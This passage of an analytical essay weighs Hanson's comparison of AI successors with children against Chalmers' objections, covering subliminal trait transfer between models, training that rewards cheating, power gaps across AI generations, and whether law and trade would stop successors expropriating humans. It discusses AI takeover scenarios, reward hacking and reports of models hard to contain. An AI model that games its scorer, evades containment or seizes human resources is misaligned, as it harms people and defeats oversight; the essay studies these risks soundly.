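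The effect is fragile, and researchers disagree about how far it extends. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaves its original settings unchanged. When they adjusted all the settings, the effect disappeared. It also generally disappeared when the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later produced the effect without LoRA, in a much smaller model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a student's preferences can shift even when nobody has planted a preference in the teacher, so results without a proper comparison group are hard to interpret.

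Tang and colleagues also measured how much the effect depends on the similarity between teacher and student. When both were copies of the same small model, 97% of the students came to prefer the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random settings and read their training text in a different order, only 19% did, with a median increase of less than one point. This transmission looks a little like heredity, since it works best between closely related models.

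The transfer is inexact, though. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared how much each of 30 related traits grew in the student. In 75.3% of cases, some other trait grew more than the teacher's own. For example, if the teacher loved emerald, the student's liking for green might grow more than its liking for emerald.

These experiments partly support Hanson's fourth premise, because models do pass on traits, sometimes without anyone intending it. But those traits can include a tendency to cheat, not just harmless preferences. Human parents also pass on traits they would rather not, but their children inherit a full human nature from them too, and spend years among people who will object to what they have picked up.

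### Upbringing and training

A child feels hunger and fear before she has learned anything, and is ready to become attached to whoever looks after her, while a neural network starts with random settings. Training on human text must do for the network, to some extent, what evolution did for the child. The text is full of grief and affection, and a network could hardly predict it well without representing them in some way. That is already a large advantage over the AI+ that Shanahan expected to be harder to understand than a lion. But knowing what hurts people doesn't guarantee good values, since that knowledge is also useful to someone who wants to hurt them.

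Natural selection shaped the feelings that human babies are born with over a very long period in which parents who didn't care for their babies left few descendants. A handful of companies choose the dispositions of AI systems, and they can do so with human welfare in mind. This is a point in favour of AI, since natural selection does not aim at anyone's welfare. But the companies also want a product that finishes the job and pleases the customer, and those aims can conflict with human welfare.

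Feedback also changes AI systems differently than it changes children. A child responds to correction largely because she wants approval, whereas a training program adjusts a network's settings whether or not the network wants anything. The program strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, including tricks that fooled the scorer. This is the most likely source of the cheating that Gray Swan measures. Children also learn to fool their parents, but they have to get along with friends, teachers and strangers who are harder to fool in the same way.

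Developers can copy a model or restore an earlier version of it, which nobody can do with a child. They can also test it in thousands of situations, find a fault and retrain it. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, which reduced its political bias, even on questions it hadn't seen. But a fault that developers miss will be in every copy of the model, whereas a badly raised child is one among millions raised separately by different people. And anyone with access to a model's parameters can retrain it for worse purposes just as easily.

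Boudry's comparison with dogs, from the comments on Hanson's 2025 post, fits AI better in some ways than the comparison with children, because developers, like breeders, choose what to keep. His examples also show how much the result depends on what the breeder wants. People bred some pit bulls and Rottweilers for aggression towards other animals. The range of cheating rates looks rather like a range of breeds, and a company that rewarded finished work without checking how the model had done it would be selecting for cheating, probably without realising. Boudry counts house cats as only partly domesticated, because most of them roam and choose their own mates, and AI systems will become more like cats as they take over building their successors.

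Cultural inheritance can therefore substitute for part of a shared biological nature. It gives AI systems detailed knowledge of what people care about, and makes it much easier for developers to produce conduct that people recognise as decent. But it doesn't seem to make that conduct stable. A human who loses her religion or starts associating with thieves still has most of the feelings she was born with, and other people can appeal to them. We don't know of anything in a language model that would reliably survive retraining in the same way.

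Shared values are therefore a weaker protection with AI successors than with children, but this protection has not failed so far, because developers can still strengthen it and the best results suggest that some do. They can strengthen it only while people decide which models to keep. After that, it would depend on whether the AI systems choosing the models had come to care about human beings or had only learned that people preferred models that seemed to care.

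## How large is the power gap, and does it break the comparison?

An AI system that only pretends to care about people can do them great harm once it is much stronger than they are. Chalmers thought this difference in strength distinguished AI successors from children. Hanson answered that a gap that large would arise only in one rather unlikely scenario.

### How power passes between human generations

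A newborn is helpless, and its parents control almost everything about its life. They keep most of that control for about two decades, which gives them time to learn what sort of person the child is becoming. When the child reaches full strength, the parents are often in their forties or fifties, with years of earning and influence still ahead. By the time the parents are frail, the child may be close to retirement.

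Even then, old people keep their property and votes, and they have allies among the middle-aged, many of whom are their children. The strongest and cleverest thirty-year-old still has to sleep, and a few ordinary people could overpower him.

The old also share in most of what makes the young more powerful. Hanson may be right that people today are vastly more capable than their distant ancestors, but most of the improvement lies in tools, knowledge and institutions, which people of any age can use. A woman of eighty can take a drug invented after she turned fifty. Growth can therefore make distant generations hugely unequal without doing the same to generations alive at the same time. Growth in AI may be different if much of the new ability lies inside AI minds, because humans could use that ability but not acquire it themselves.

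An AI model's equivalent of childhood is also very short. Its developers control it while they train and test it, but it has its full capabilities as soon as it starts work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls for legal limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He suggests a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. The wait could be 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later, according to Patel (2026) in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*.

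Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate, and supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to reach a decisive level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, and waiting 90 days for each would add up to about a year and a half, compared with the roughly eighteen years parents get with one child.

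### Chalmers' two problems

Hanson proposed contracts under which older generations would pay younger ones to keep certain loyalties. Chalmers replied in one paragraph that there are "enormous differences in power" between AI+ systems and humans, but not between old and young, and that these differences create two problems.

The first is that humans may not have enough to offer. A payment has to be worth more to the AI+ than what it could gain another way. If it could seize a power station, an offer to rent the station on good terms would not be very tempting. The second is that AI+ systems may have little incentive to respect human law. People obey the law partly because others can punish them and partly because they need a stable society, and a much stronger party might have neither reason.

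Chalmers then argued that both problems depend on what the systems value. If their values and motives are enough like ours, we may have something they want, and they may have reason to care about legal stability. He thought even this was far from clear, given what happened when human societies invaded the lands of indigenous ones. If their values are unlike ours, we can infer little about how they will behave from how humans do. He concluded that anyone who follows Hanson's approach must still ensure that the systems' values "fall within an appropriate range".

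He did not appeal here to evolved human nature or the speed at which values change. Other critics of Hanson added those points. The argument from power would apply equally to biological descendants with redesigned brains, if they were strong enough, and to AI successors whose values had stayed the same for a thousand years.

The comparison with indigenous societies is brief, but it may be the best evidence Chalmers offers. Invaders and invaded had the same basic emotions, and they often traded and made treaties before the stronger side took the land. Their shared nature evidently did not protect the weaker side. Infants are even weaker relative to their parents, but most parents treat them well because they love them. When power is very unequal, the fate of the weaker party seems to depend mainly on what the stronger one wants, which supports Chalmers' conclusion about values.

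His argument has a gap at the start. An AI+ need only be more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and very intelligent people are not usually very powerful. A single AI+ with no money, body or followers would not have an enormous advantage over humanity. But elsewhere in the same reply, Chalmers describes how a large advantage could arise without much greater intelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Enough fast copies of a moderately superhuman mind could do something similar, so humans might face an enormous power gap well before anyone built an AI++.

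### Hanson's answer about neighbouring generations

Hanson replied in *When Is "Soon"?* that people many generations apart have always differed enormously in power, and that the later ones have had little incentive to do what the earlier ones wanted. He thought conflict stayed manageable mainly because generations alive at the same time had roughly comparable power, and much less because they shared values.

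Chalmers therefore needs a reason to expect neighbouring generations to stop being comparable. Hanson thinks the only such reason is foom. In his example, an apparently harmless machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world, and its values change radically along the way. He agrees that familiar ways of managing conflict would not work in that case. But Chalmers said he was discussing growth over centuries, so Hanson asks him either to admit that he has foom in mind or to explain why gradual growth raises the same worry.

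Chalmers compares AI successors with humans, while Hanson compares each generation with the next. Hanson's comparison is the right one if the weaker generation has died by the time the much stronger one arrives. People born in 1500, for example, don't have to bargain with us because they are dead. If humans are still alive when much stronger AIs arrive, Chalmers' comparison is the right one.

Hanson's thought experiment about brains preserved in plastic deals with this second case. If a generation lasts 25 years and the economy doubles every thousand years, people who sleep through a thousand generations miss 25 doublings and wake to an economy more than 30 million times larger. Even so, it is hard to believe that their return would make conflict between generations unmanageable.

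But the sleepers would own so little that nobody would gain much by robbing them. Humans would begin the transition to AI successors owning nearly all the land, power stations and computer chips, which would give them far more to bargain with than the sleepers have but would also make them a far more valuable target.

### Ten generations in one lifetime

Suppose that the first generation of AI is twice as capable as humans, and that each later generation is twice as capable as the one before. There is no sudden explosion in capability, or "foom", but after n generations the newest AI is 2ⁿ times as capable as humans. A person who lived through ten generations would face AI 1,024 times as capable as humans. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has a unit for measuring "twice as capable" across everything a mind can do, but the compounding doesn't depend on the unit.

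This seems to answer Hanson's challenge. If humans change little and live through many generations of AI, even a gradual process can leave them facing the sort of power gap he associated with foom. They can no longer rely on being roughly a match for the newest generation, but they might still be safe if each generation restrained the next.

If capability grows in small steps, the older generations may be able to resist the newest one by acting together. Suppose that power is proportional to capability, that it adds up across generations, and that every generation keeps what it has. If humans start with a power of 1 and each generation is twice as powerful as the last, the tenth generation has a power of 1,024, while humans and the first nine generations have 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 between them. If each generation were three times as powerful as the last, the older ones would together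 have only about half the power of the newest.

The older generations also have a reason to cooperate. The ninth generation knows that the tenth will soon be stronger, and the tenth knows the same about the eleventh. Each would benefit from a rule that the newest generation must not attack older ones.

Humans contribute only 1 of the 1,023 units in this alliance, which could easily manage without them. The AI generations might agree on a rule that protected only AI systems, and none of them would be weaker for it. In a family, the middle generation usually loves the grandparents and would fight for them even if they contributed nothing.

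A defender of the chain could reply that dropping the weakest member sets a dangerous precedent. If the alliance abandons humans, the first generation of AI becomes the weakest member and should worry about being dropped next. The second generation should then worry about losing the first, and so on up the chain, so every generation would have a selfish reason to keep humans in. But this argument works only if there is no obvious place to stop, and the line between biological and artificial minds is an obvious place. Human alliances have often excluded people by clan, race or nation without going on to exclude more of their members. So whether a successor runs on silicon may matter, even if it makes no difference to how the successor thinks.

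Protection is also more likely to fail over a longer chain of generations. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing it on, independently of the others, it has an 86% chance of surviving three generations but only a 60% chance of surviving ten. If each generation's chance is 99%, the chance of surviving ten is about 90%. In the past, humans needed protection from only two or three younger generations before they died.

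In a gradual scenario, intermediate generations of AI can protect humans only if they are still running. Developers usually stop running old models once better ones are available, because the new ones make better use of the same chips. If the first eight generations have been switched off, humans face the ninth and tenth almost alone. To maintain a balance of power, somebody would have to keep older systems running and give them substantial resources of their own. Those systems would also need to be willing to defend humans, or at least a rule that covered humans.

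Chalmers discusses a related proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for an "AI Nanny", an AI+ system that would stop anyone from building further AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objected that such a guardian would be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same level, so by the time a guardian of level n existed, somebody would probably have an ordinary system of level n + 1, which would make the guardian obsolete. On Hanson's view, a guardian one level behind would be close enough in ability to the newest system that it could still restrain it, particularly with allies. Which of them is right depends on how much more capable each level is than the one before.

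### Would rival AI systems protect humans?

Competition gives Hanson another reason to expect safety in a gradual world. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* describes a future in which many suppliers sell AI systems of similar ability that improve step by step. Competition already limits the harm that powerful parties do. Armies restrain each other, and employers can't exploit workers too badly if the workers can get jobs elsewhere. Hanson expects the same to hold when AI systems take over these roles. A clever AI would face other clever AIs, and humans would have AI advisers.

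Hanson also thinks people have experience with losing control. If an AI that schedules a firm's taxis stopped sending them to the right places, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran an army and stopped obeying its government could do more damage, but human officers stage coups too, and governments have ways of preventing them. Hanson sees no reason to worry much more about an AI taking control of other people's firms or armies than about a group of humans doing so. He adds that firms and governments are already far more intelligent than any individual, and that people don't seem much worse off for it.

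The last comparison helps Hanson only up to a point, since firms and governments can't act without human workers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse. A government that killed all its citizens would also have nobody left to run it. An army of AI systems would not depend on people in this way.

Competition also protects a weak party best when the strong compete for something only the weak party can give them. Employers bid against each other for workers because they need their work. Rival armies can restrain each other and still divide a weaker country between them, as the European powers did with most of Africa in the late nineteenth century. Hanson finds it implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into a single system to escape competition. He is probably right, but a few agreements about who would take what were enough for the European powers to divide most of Africa without merging.

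### Large gaps without a sudden leap

Colonial history also shows that a large power gap can open between people alive at the same time without anything as sudden as foom. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes how most economies grew at similarly slow rates for centuries, until industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving notes that income per head in Mali was roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is roughly a twenty-fifth today. The gap widened because Britain's economy grew faster over a long period.

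The same figures are evidence against a simple link between the size of a gap and bad treatment. France conquered the region that is now Mali in the late nineteenth century, when the income gap between rich and poor countries was presumably smaller than it is now. Mali has been independent since 1960, even though the gap has remained very large. Changes in what powerful countries want, and in what they let each other do, seem to have mattered more. Income is also only a rough guide to what one group can do to another.

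Faster growth can widen a gap even if the country or company that is behind follows the same path as the leader. If capacity doubles every D months and a follower is always L months behind, the leader has 2^(L/D) times the follower's capacity, so the ratio rises as D falls. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers what would happen if advanced AI made economic growth speed up over time. An initial lead would then keep growing, and the leading country might come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone.

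| Time for capacity to double | Leader's advantage over a follower three months behind | Leader's advantage over a follower six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1% | 2% |
| 1 year | 19% | 41% |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

A delay that hardly matters now could therefore be decisive in a much faster economy, even if the delay gets no longer. This is a problem for Hanson, who expects the economy to have a doubling time of months in the next era. His condition that neighbours have comparable power gets harder to meet as growth accelerates, unless new ideas also spread faster.

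Hanson thinks ideas do now spread faster. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his long 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky about foom. In it, Hanson listed things that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead will be larger if each win makes the next one easier, or if success depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. It will be smaller if competitors need each other's products or can easily find out what the others are doing. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the transitions to farming and industry were much less one-sided. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to information leaking out, partly because people shared more standards.

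A commenter in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a discussion of a later post by Hanson, objects that those transitions were quite one-sided too. By the commenter's estimates, humans began as a few thousand people in East Africa, farming began among 100,000 to a million people in Mesopotamia, and industry began among a few million in Britain. Each new way of life took over most of the world. The figures are rough, and farming also began independently elsewhere, but the main point holds. Information leaked to those close and organised enough to use it, and many of the others were displaced.

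### How far ahead could one system get?

Hanson's favourite example of a takeover that never happened is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better ones. His team had an excellent head start, demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without becoming radically productive. Hanson thinks this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools didn't feed back into their own improvement quickly or strongly enough. He thought human brains took over the world because they had this kind of feedback.

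AI companies now have more of it than Engelbart did, as METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic suggests. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, said that the company's Astra model was probably its biggest competitive advantage while nobody outside could use it, and that it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months (Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of AI agent work for each day of human work.

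Researchers disagree about where this leads. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the view that once AI does all the research, progress will depend only on how good each developer's AI is at research. The leader's AI would be better, so even a small lead would grow faster and faster until nobody could catch up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) presents preliminary evidence that better software alone could compress years of progress into months or less.

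*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that stories of a very fast takeoff assume both that intelligence gives a huge advantage and that everything happens quickly, and that these assumptions conflict. In a modelled case where the remaining problems were easy, superintelligence was only 1.8 times as fast as an agent that acted at random. Intelligence helps much more when there are many possible answers and misleading evidence, but then even a brilliant agent has to spend time finding out which answers are right. This seems a good reason to doubt takeovers that depend on rapid discoveries in the physical world. It is a weaker argument against an intelligence explosion in software, where an AI can run many experiments without waiting for anything to be built.

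So far, no developer's public models are far ahead. The clearest comparison is between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago the best closed models had reached the scores of the best open ones. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. At release, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, so the gap is not obviously widening or closing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, likewise thinks the United States is not close to being many years ahead of China.

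The gap in ability can grow even when the lag in time stays the same. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index of capabilities, which is about 2 points a month. According to Globaia, which charts the same index, the top score rose from 122 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026, an average of about 1.2 points a month. The same delay therefore seems to correspond to a larger gap in ability than it used to, as Patel expects.

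Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from more than two dozen sources that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Patel thinks this gap will grow, because releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't speed up research. He proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. This rule would help keep power comparable, since outsiders would have something close to the leader's abilities before the leader used them to build the next model. At least two companies now have strong unreleased models, which fits Hanson's picture of competing systems better than that of a lone machine in a basement.

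A company that got far ahead might stay dominant even after others had caught up technically. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how it could use a temporary lead to buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, or to shape regulation in its favour. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether even an intelligence explosion would put one country in such a position. Rivals could sabotage the leader's work with cyberattacks, though its defences might improve too. A dominant country would also have to stay in control of its own AI, and very rapid progress makes that harder. This is a good argument against racing for national advantage, but it should not reassure humans in general, because if the country lost control, the AI itself might become the dominant power.

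All these comparisons are between AI systems or their developers. They suggest that AI successors may well have rivals of similar strength, but not that humans will keep up with any of them. Humans are already well behind on some mental tasks. Mills says that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

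Despite its ability, the version of Claude that proved the hypothesis owns nothing and runs on computers that people can switch off, so humans still hold most of the power. AI systems will gain power as people give them money, authority and control of machinery, and people could choose to do this much more slowly than the systems improve. How long people will have that choice is less certain. Mills' sources say that the strongest internal models have been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain in tests.

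## Could law and trade protect humans from successors with other values?

Most people live among richer, more powerful strangers who don't care about them in particular. They are usually safe, partly because the strangers gain more from trading with them than from robbing them, and partly because the law punishes robbers. Hanson thinks law and trade could protect humans from AI successors in the same way. If so, a successor's values would matter much less than Chalmers supposed, even after humans had lost the power to switch it off.

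### Choosing a country to retire in

In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they wanted in the future. Most wanted weak ones that would be short, stupid and easy to kill. About two dozen experts at a workshop around that time would accept very capable robots, but mostly agreed that they needed the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the point. If you had to leave your country for good, you would want a new one where your skills earned a good living, goods were cheap, and nobody was likely to rob or kill you. You probably wouldn't choose it by its answers to the World Values Survey. If you were about to retire, your skills would matter less, but you would still care about prices and safety.

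Hanson thinks people should choose their robots in much the same way. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, the best ones are competent, law-abiding partners. Later, humans will be like retirees, with little to sell, and will mainly need robots to respect their property. He expects the economy to be so rich that even a modest income will buy a comfortable life. He allows that other people's values matter a little. People who share your love of a hiking trail will crowd it, for instance, and newcomers to a democracy might vote to change the laws you rely on.

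Hanson returned to the subject in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a 2010 response to Chalmers, looking for a reason to fear robots that isn't also a reason to fear foreigners. Our ancestors feared strangers because their ways of keeping the peace worked only among people they knew. Hanson thinks this fear is out of date, since contracts and treaties now work between people with little in common, provided they can translate each other's languages and know what behaviour to expect. People also fear being outbid by richer foreigners, but that problem is worst when both want the same things. If the foreigners prefer mountain views, you may still be able to afford a house by the sea.

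Hanson takes the remaining risks, war and theft, seriously. He thinks countries have reduced both mainly by getting better at making commitments and checking that others keep them, and that empathy has helped little. When readers took him to mean that robots' values make no difference, he added that humans and robots should live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and should keep the peace between them through the same institutions each group uses internally.

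The retirement comparison is limited, though, because people retiring abroad are choosing among human societies. They can ignore the values surveys and assume that people in Portugal, for example, object to murder. They can also check crime rates to see how the inhabitants behave, and leave if things go badly. Humans would have no such record for a society of AI successors, and might have nowhere else to go.

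### Retirement and bequest contracts

The retirement contracts Hanson favours are ordinary savings, such as an annuity that younger people pay to a worker after she retires. A bequest contract would continue after her death. She might leave money in a trust that paid her descendants only while they kept her religion or spoke her language. Even a small sum could buy a lot of loyalty if it were left to grow first. At 5% a year above inflation, $10,000 becomes about $1.3 million in a century.

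With AI successors, humans would own part of an economy run by AI systems and live on the income. They could also pay the systems to preserve things humans care about, such as old cities. Hanson, in *Chalmers Reply #2*, compares this with Chalmers' ideal, in which people could prove in advance that an AI system and every system it built would have benign values. He thinks contracts would need much less control over everybody's research and have many successful precedents. He expects successors to honour them mainly because so much else depends on contract law. If they broke old promises to humans, they would have less reason to trust each other's promises.

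Hanson also admits that courts enforce few conditions on bequests, because people dislike letting "dead hands" control the living. This is a problem for his argument, because it shows that a society can refuse to enforce one class of promise while the rest of its contract law works well.

The refusal is less thorough than he suggests. *The Invisible Hand from the Grave* describes the will of Wellington R. Burt, a nineteenth-century railroad industrialist, who tied up his fortune until 21 years after the death of the last surviving grandchild born in his lifetime. His descendants waited 91 years for the money. Waggoner (2010), in *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control*, reports that several American states had changed their laws to allow trusts that last for centuries or forever, and that the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers, thought this was unwise. But the living decide how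 much control to allow the dead. Humans under AI successors would still be alive to object, though objecting might not help them much if they had neither votes nor force.

### When would successors honour human claims?

A commenter in *On owning galaxies* takes it as obvious that nobody keeps anything if AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of the people who made it. Hanson's view implies that this is too quick. Even successors who cared nothing for humans would respect human property as long as

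gain from seizure < value of trade with humans + penalty other successors impose

Hanson claims that law can work even if successors have no affection for humans, so the inequality leaves affection out. But it does assume that successors weigh costs and benefits and care about the future. The best recent defence of a similar view is *The case for AI property rights* by Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. Assadi imagines an AI that only wants paperclips. It could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and might well think this safer than a revolution. Law therefore makes more kinds of values tolerable, but not all of them, since Assadi concedes that an AI with the desires of a serial killer would not be open to such a bargain.

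The first of Chalmers' two problems was that a large power gap shrinks the value of trade. Economists have a standard reply. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or inspect 10 warehouses, and a human can write one report or inspect one warehouse. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up ten reports for each inspection it does, while the human gives up only one. Both gain if the AI gives the human five reports in exchange for an inspection. The human has a comparative advantage in inspecting.

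In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) rely on this to argue that humans and AI systems could trade profitably for longer than many people expect. A forum discussion of their proposal, also titled *AI rights for human safety*, adds that as American factories became more productive, manufactured goods got cheaper and manufacturing's share of the economy fell. Work that machines can't do could likewise become a larger part of the economy as automated work gets cheaper. But one participant objects that all work can be automated in the long run. If someone can build a new AI to do a job for less than a human needs to live on, nobody will hire the human.

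The objection seems decisive for the long run, because comparative advantage ensures that there is some wage at which a human is worth hiring, but that wage may be too low to live on. Hanson himself points out that most horses couldn't earn their keep once there were cars. He answers that humans, unlike horses, can own things. But property adds little to the trade term in the inequality, because an AI that rents a field from a human could seize it and still get the same benefit from it. A successor has a reason to keep trading only for things it would lose without human cooperation, such as human work or company.

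The case for law therefore depends mostly on the penalty, which Assadi emphasizes. He asks why the other 49 American states don't divide up Alaska's wealth of about a trillion dollars. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would wonder whether they were next and stop working and investing. As evidence, he cites the Bolsheviks' seizure of land and factories after 1917, when industrial output fell by about 80%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation can't explain the whole collapse, but it presumably explains a good part of it.

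We can calculate how large the penalty would have to be. Suppose humans own a share h of wealth, successors own the rest, and seizing the human share would destroy a fraction d of the successors' own wealth by frightening them. If we ignore trade and the cost of fighting, seizure would leave the successors poorer when d(1 − h) is greater than h.

| Humans' share of all wealth | Loss that would make seizure unprofitable |
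|---|---|
| 1% | more than 1% of successors' wealth |
| 10% | more than 11% |
| 33% | more than 50% |
| 50% or more | no loss is large enough |

Humans are therefore safest, as far as this penalty goes, when they own very little. They now own everything, but they can also switch the machines off. The danger would come if they lost that power while they still owned a large share. The calculation also treats successors as a single group. A single AI would have a much stronger incentive to take human property if it kept everything it seized while others bore most of the damage.

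### Could successors exclude only humans?

Successors would lose less than 1% if none of them felt threatened, and the line between biological and artificial minds gives them an obvious place to stop.

Human societies have often drawn lines like this. Before the Civil War, courts in the American South denied enslaved people the right to own property while enforcing contracts for the sale of those same people. South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 barred Black people from buying land in most of the country, while white South Africans continued to buy land, borrow against it and sue each other over it. Neither system was brought down by a fear among the privileged group that they would be next. Foreign sanctions eventually hurt South Africa, but they arose partly from their supporters' values, since many of the people who campaigned for them thought apartheid was wrong.

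Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote the famous confession about not speaking out when the Nazis came for others, as an example of the line moving. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and accepted discrimination against Jews, but he became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. This shows only that a boundary can move when it is unclear who falls on which side, and there is hardly any such doubt about humans and computer programs.

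Assadi's discussion of the Cherokee is more revealing. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needs less land than hunting, so that settlers could have the rest. The Cherokee did so and set up a government modelled on the American one. They had treaties, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. The United States expelled them anyway. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes learned that American promises were worthless and fought harder. He may be right that this harmed the United States, but the resistance came from other potential victims and didn't save the Cherokee. A loss of confidence among white Americans would have mattered most, but they do not seem to have doubted that their own property rights were secure.

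He attributes the expulsion partly to racism and partly to the government's failure to keep settlers out, and notes that neither is the cold calculation people usually fear from AI. This is fair, but he concedes a good deal to Chalmers here. If treaties and courts can fail because the stronger side has the wrong attitudes, its attitudes matter even where there are laws.

In *48*, a long interview with Assadi, the podcast host Filan (2026) proposed instead that successors could take property from whoever no longer did useful work. Assadi replied that AI systems will expect to become obsolete too, as better ones arrive, and will want to keep what they have saved. Even a system that could never become obsolete might hesitate to seize property, because weaker systems would fear for their savings and demand higher wages. Filan pointed out that the strong system could instead take the weaker ones'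 computers and run copies of itself on them, which human conquerors can't do. Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker systems could threaten to destroy theirs rather than give them up.

But like an alliance between AI generations, the rule could leave humans out, giving pensions to every retired AI and nobody else. Filan also noted that most of us eat pork, even though we could treat animals well in the hope that AI systems would one day follow the example. Assadi thinks the comparison fails because animals can't understand or keep a bargain, and because most people have never thought about what AI systems might learn from how we treat animals. He prefers to compare humans with a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man couldn't understand how Amazon works, but Amazon doesn't rob him. However, he lives under a government of other humans, who would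 object if it did.

Assadi's most plausible example of a total expropriation that benefited the expropriators is the British colonisation of Tasmania. The Tasmanians had been isolated for some 12,000 years, had very simple technology and no authorities who could sign a treaty, and shared no legal system with the settlers. He concludes that humans will be safer if AI systems enter our legal system gradually and come to depend on it. This is close to Hanson's advice about living intermingled. If humans and AI systems owned shares in the same companies and lent each other money, cancelling only the human claims would be complicated, and many AI systems would lose customers or partners. Such ties would raise the penalty for expropriation, though successors could slowly undo them if they saw an advantage in doing so.

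Successors could also do great harm without breaking a contract. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagines 100 trillion AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it rusts metal and feeds fires. They would subsidise oxygen for everyone already alive who needed it, but anyone born later would have to buy it. Because nobody owns the air, this wouldn't be theft. The commenter adds that hyperinflation could wipe out old savings. Sharing institutions with successors wouldn't prevent this kind of harm, because a rule that is convenient for machines can kill animals.

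### Savings in a very fast economy

If the law holds for the time being, people will still need something to live on. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) expects that once robots do nearly all the work, this will have to be assets such as shares, patents and land. He expects the value of these assets to grow about as fast as the economy, but adds that anyone without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

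If $100,000 in savings grew as fast as an economy that doubles every three months, it would double 20 times in five years and be worth about $105 billion. That would buy an extraordinary amount of anything machines can make more of, but less of anything scarce. If land prices also rose as fast as the economy, it would buy only as much land as $100,000 does now.

The savings could also be expropriated. If the chance of that is 1% during each three-month doubling, the chance of keeping them through n doublings is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 82% over five years, but only about 9% over sixty years, or 240 doublings. Growth could not really continue for that long, but the result would be the same if the risk stayed at 1% every three months after growth stopped. For a 90% chance of keeping the savings for sixty years, the risk in each three-month period would have to be below about one in 2,300.

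A risk of 1% per doubling is tolerable today. The economy doubles about every fifteen years, so a saver would have a 96% chance of getting through sixty years without expropriation. The danger would be greater if much more history fit into one life, provided that the risk of expropriation follows the pace of events rather than the calendar. Hanson's account suggests that it does. In the same essay, he considers emulated human minds that run a thousand times faster than ours. He thinks the main long-run danger to humans would be wars and revolutions among these emulations, since they might fit a few thousand years of history into a few of our years. He hopes that emulations who had retired to a slower life would be allies of humans, because they would face the same danger.

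Hanson also finds it reassuring that "we rarely kill our retirees and take their stuff". But retirees vote, and workers expect to retire one day, and many of them love someone who already has. Emulations might feel much the same, but other AI systems might not, and Filan doubts that developers would build AI systems that wanted to retire.

Savers could lose out even if nobody stole anything. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that the most profitable assets in an AI economy may be new ones, such as ownership of AI minds, and that people who own most of today's capital may be slow to switch. If someone's savings of $100,000 doubled every four months while the economy doubled every three, they would have about $3.3 billion after five years, but their share of the economy would have fallen to one thirty-second of what it was.

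### Does order depend on people caring about each other?

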